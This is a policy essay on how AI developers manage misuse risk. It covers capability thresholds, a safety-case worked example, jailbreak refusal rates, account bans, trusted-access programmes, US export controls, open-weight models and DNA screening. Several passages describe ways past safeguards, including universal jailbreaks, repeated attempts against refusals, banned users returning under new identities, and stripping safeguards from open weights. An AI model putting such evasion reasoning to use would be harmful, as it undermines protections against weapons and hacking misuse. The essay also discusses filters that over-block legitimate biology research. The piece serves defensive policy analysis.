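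The misuse thresholds also omit surveillance, which is more worrying. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform needed ordinary software engineering skills, and a model can excel at those without reaching any of the thresholds. The same is true of the software a government would need to replace its censors and clerks.

The danger from a combination of moderate abilities can also escape notice. Suppose a plot requires a break-in, a deception and a way to move the money, and a criminal has a 30% chance of succeeding at each. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the chance of completing all three rises from 2.7% to 21.6%, an eightfold increase. An assessor who looked at one field at a time would see only a doubling, and might reasonably decide that none of the three had reached a dangerous level.

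Google DeepMind defines its weapons and hacking thresholds by the additional harm a model would cause in particular scenarios, and it takes general abilities such as reasoning and tool use into account. In principle, an assessor who works through a whole scenario is more likely to notice that several modest improvements add up than one who checks a list of skills, but this approach still depends on someone thinking of the scenario.

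A rising capability floor is harder to fit into these policies because it can improve every field a little without pushing any one past its threshold. The companies track parts of it. OpenAI studies whether models can carry out long tasks without direction, and a model that could complete all the laboratory work for a biological threat would have to be competent at every step. The closest thing to a human-level threshold is the middle tier for loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework, which OpenAI calls exploratory. It describes a model that can reliably evade detection and is broadly equivalent to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, with some relative strengths and weaknesses.

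### When a company can't rule out a danger

The companies have usually acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Adding protections when a danger can't be ruled out is a good rule if the company treats a weak test as a reason for doubt, because a company that is reassured by a weak test will act too late.

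GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in any field, which it did in hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out this level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

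OpenAI's framework says that the company will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The halt was partial and short. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. The threshold did change what the company did, and OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. But the release came 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI itself decided that the work done in that time was enough.

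### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one before it publicly releases a model at a critical level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer.

The developer first estimates how much harm people would do with the model if it had no safeguards. Testers then try to get past the safeguards, and the developer measures how much effort this takes. From that effort, the developer uses a mathematical model to estimate how many attackers the safeguards would deter and how much risk would remain. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so it can respond quickly if someone finds an easier way past the safeguards.

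Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 0.2% chance without AI. The unprotected model then adds 0.8 successful attacks a year. Testers find that getting useful help from a protected version takes weeks of skilled work, and the developer judges that only ten of the 100 attackers would manage it. The other 90 go ahead without AI. The protected model therefore adds 0.08 successful attacks a year, 90% fewer than the unprotected one.

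These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see how fragile the result is:

| Assumption | Successful attacks a year that the model adds |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.80 |
| Safeguards stop 90 of the 100 attackers from getting help | 0.08 |
| The same, but the ten who get through are five times as capable as the average attacker | 0.40 |
| Safeguards stop 90 attackers, but an easy way round them is public for a tenth of the year | 0.15 |

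The third row is the most troubling. It leaves both of the average attacker's chances of success unchanged, with AI and without it, but assumes that the people persistent and skilled enough to get past the safeguards are also the most likely to succeed. This assumption seems very plausible. The safeguards still stop 90% of the attackers but remove only half of the added risk.

Measuring the testers' effort is the strongest step, because the developer can observe it directly, though paid testers may be more skilled or less patient than an attacker. The estimate of harm without safeguards is much weaker, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. Righetti's range for epidemics, for example, was very wide. The last step is probably the weakest, because hardly anyone has data on how a would-be mass murderer responds to a chatbot that keeps refusing.

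In its argument about known weapons, Anthropic focuses on "universal jailbreaks", methods that get detailed and accurate answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. This makes sense because building a weapon requires answers to many questions. An attacker who had to spend a day finding a new trick for each of 100 questions would need more than three months, while one with a universal jailbreak could ask them all in an afternoon. Anthropic uses one set of filters to block dangerous exchanges as they happen and a more powerful set to look for jailbreaks afterwards.

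A safety case also assumes that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models over eleven months without the biological-weapons filters, according to The Next Web. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows who they are, so the risk was presumably lower than it would seem from the number of chats. But an assessor who had tested only the public product would not have discovered that contractors had access without these filters.

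### Filters and their cost to researchers

In September 2026, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said "we cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. It had already restricted a wide range of biology on its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

This does not mean that the models have crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace a world-leading specialist. But a model could still greatly help a specialist, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic thus imposed its widest restrictions in response to a danger below its own written threshold. That was prudent, but it suggests that the threshold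 is in the wrong place.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Filters sent the biology questions they detected to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The diverted questions included those from professional scientists and from people trying to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts, and in August it announced that the new version had cut these diversions by about 85%.

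Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admitted that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of the blocked work could save lives. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has not published how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% improvement reduced safety.

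Even an accurate filter can block far more honest questions than malicious ones, because honest users vastly outnumber malicious ones. If one biology question in 100,000 came from somebody planning an attack, a filter that caught 99% of those questions and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block about 1,000 honest questions for every malicious one. Filters also add to the cost of running the models. Amodei put the cost of the biological-weapons filters at around 5% of the total.

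The misuse cases are fairly good evidence that the filters work on what Anthropic designed them to catch. The filters blocked every known request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and they restricted the bird flu researcher to weak models. But two other researchers worked on toxins mostly unhindered, because the filters mainly target known weapons that a novice could use to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the toxin work would lead to painkillers or poisons, and a filter can't determine that from the questions alone.

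### Refusals and banned users who return

OpenAI reports that in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get round the model's rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals, so an attacker's chance of success against the whole system should be lower.

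Account monitoring limits the number of attempts an attacker can make. If one failed attempt in five led to a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned would be about 32%. If the attacker could return twice under new names, the chance would rise to 68%.

Banned users can regain access. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and worked with partners to take down the networks it relied on. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new accounts under new identities. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected with the group.

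A ban therefore mostly delays an attacker. It can still be worthwhile, because the attacker loses time and money, and each new account gives investigators another chance to notice them. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. This helps only while OpenAI can recognise those users, which is another reason to check who customers are before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities.

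### Trusted access

Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programmes, in which a company vets users and relaxes the safeguards for them. It now sells the same model in two versions. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while vetted users get Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate application schemes for life scientists and security teams.

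OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have a contract with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some scientists doing beneficial work. The company looks at an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

The same idea can work for specialised biology tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that developers rate each tool by risk and do more to verify users of the riskier ones. It suggests that people could use a tool through an online service with appropriate oversight. This could even widen access, because scientists wouldn't need the computers or skills to run the tool themselves.

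It is easier to check where someone works than what the work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. They would have passed a check of their qualifications and honestly said that this was their purpose. Several of the researchers in Anthropic's cases also worked at credible institutions. Companies therefore need to keep some record of what trusted users do, which may deter scientists whose work is confidential.

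Trusted access also favours people who already have connections. A large drug company can negotiate a contract more easily than a small laboratory in Kenya. In a syndicated story carried by NDTV, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Governments could answer part of this objection by setting the criteria for access and hearing appeals, though scientists in countries those governments distrust would probably still be at a disadvantage.

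AI companies' staff have the most access to their models. Google DeepMind thinks that background checks and access restrictions are enough protection against misuse by insiders for now. Anthropic's present security standard doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Those controls would be a real safeguard against a seizure of power, but Anthropic hasn't committed to them unconditionally.

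### The June 2026 export controls

Governments can also decide who gets access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that the government was concerned about cybersecurity and still limited Mythos 5 to approved US organisations after lifting the ban.

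An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary framework and said it did not require licensing. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. If so, the system is unpredictable, because Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold and even customers who had read it carefully would have had no warning that the models might become unavailable for 19 days.

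The ban showed that a government can quickly stop the distribution of a closed model, but it also cut off people who were using the models for defence. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving about 200 organisations access to Mythos so they could find flaws in software. The 150 new organisations came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications companies.

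### Open-weight models

Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, ban a user or see what anyone does with them. Anyone with the right skills can also remove the safeguards. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data instead, but Lukosiute's weekend experiment suggests that a coding agent can help put it back.

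Closed and open-weight models differ most when something goes wrong. If a developer finds a serious weakness in a closed model and repairs it within a month, attackers have a month to exploit it. If the same weakness is in an open-weight model, they can exploit it for as long as the model remains useful, which might be several years. Because developers can't rely on monitoring or rapid repairs after an open-weight release, the safety case has to show that the model would be acceptably safe with no safeguards, or that defences elsewhere would be enough.

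Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed ones can help. If Casper's estimate of a six-month lag holds for hacking, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra will appear in about March 2027, which would fit AISI's forecast. The lag may be longer for particular skills, and it could grow if the leading companies speed up their research or stop competitors from copying their models.

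There is still a serious case for open-weight models. Researchers can examine them in ways a company might not allow, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records elsewhere. Scientists whose requests are blocked by Fable's filters can adapt an open-weight model to their own work. Open-weight models also give people an alternative if a company raises its prices or a government orders it to cut off their access. And if the greatest danger is that a small group will have exclusive control of powerful AI, wide access helps protect against that.

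These benefits are strongest for models that would do little damage without safeguards. They are much weaker for a model that could help thousands of people make a biological weapon, because access for honest users wouldn't undo a pandemic. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the company can release weights even above a critical threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It can also consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already public. Considering this is logical for any single release, but if every developer does it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

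### Defences outside the model

The best use of a six-month lead is to prepare for its end. In cybersecurity, that means giving defenders the strongest models first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's programme for Mythos and OpenAI's for Astra both do this. Six months may still be too short for a hospital that has to wait for the manufacturer to fix flaws in an old scanner.

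Google DeepMind relies partly on such defences when it decides how well to protect its own models from theft. It recommends only moderately strong security for a model that greatly helps hackers, because automated defence and changes in people's behaviour should limit the damage if someone steals it. It accepts that defences against some biological and chemical threats are harder to build, but it recommends the same level of security there because the people and groups who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. That argument is weaker if a more capable thief might publish the weights.

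In biology, the most useful outside defence may be screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Partial coverage helps much less than it seems to, because an attacker can choose the supplier. If 38 out of 40 companies caught every dangerous order, an attacker who knew about the other two could order from them. Even careful suppliers need to share information. If each one catches 90% of dangerous orders, someone who tries three of them has a 27% chance of getting at least one order through, unless the first refusal alerts the others. Screening can also miss a new design that doesn't resemble any known dangerous sequence.

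OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes that expert teams use AI to identify threats earlier and develop countermeasures. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. These measures will take longer to put in place than a new filter, and AI companies can't carry them out alone. But compulsory screening and faster vaccines would protect people even from attackers who use an open-weight model.
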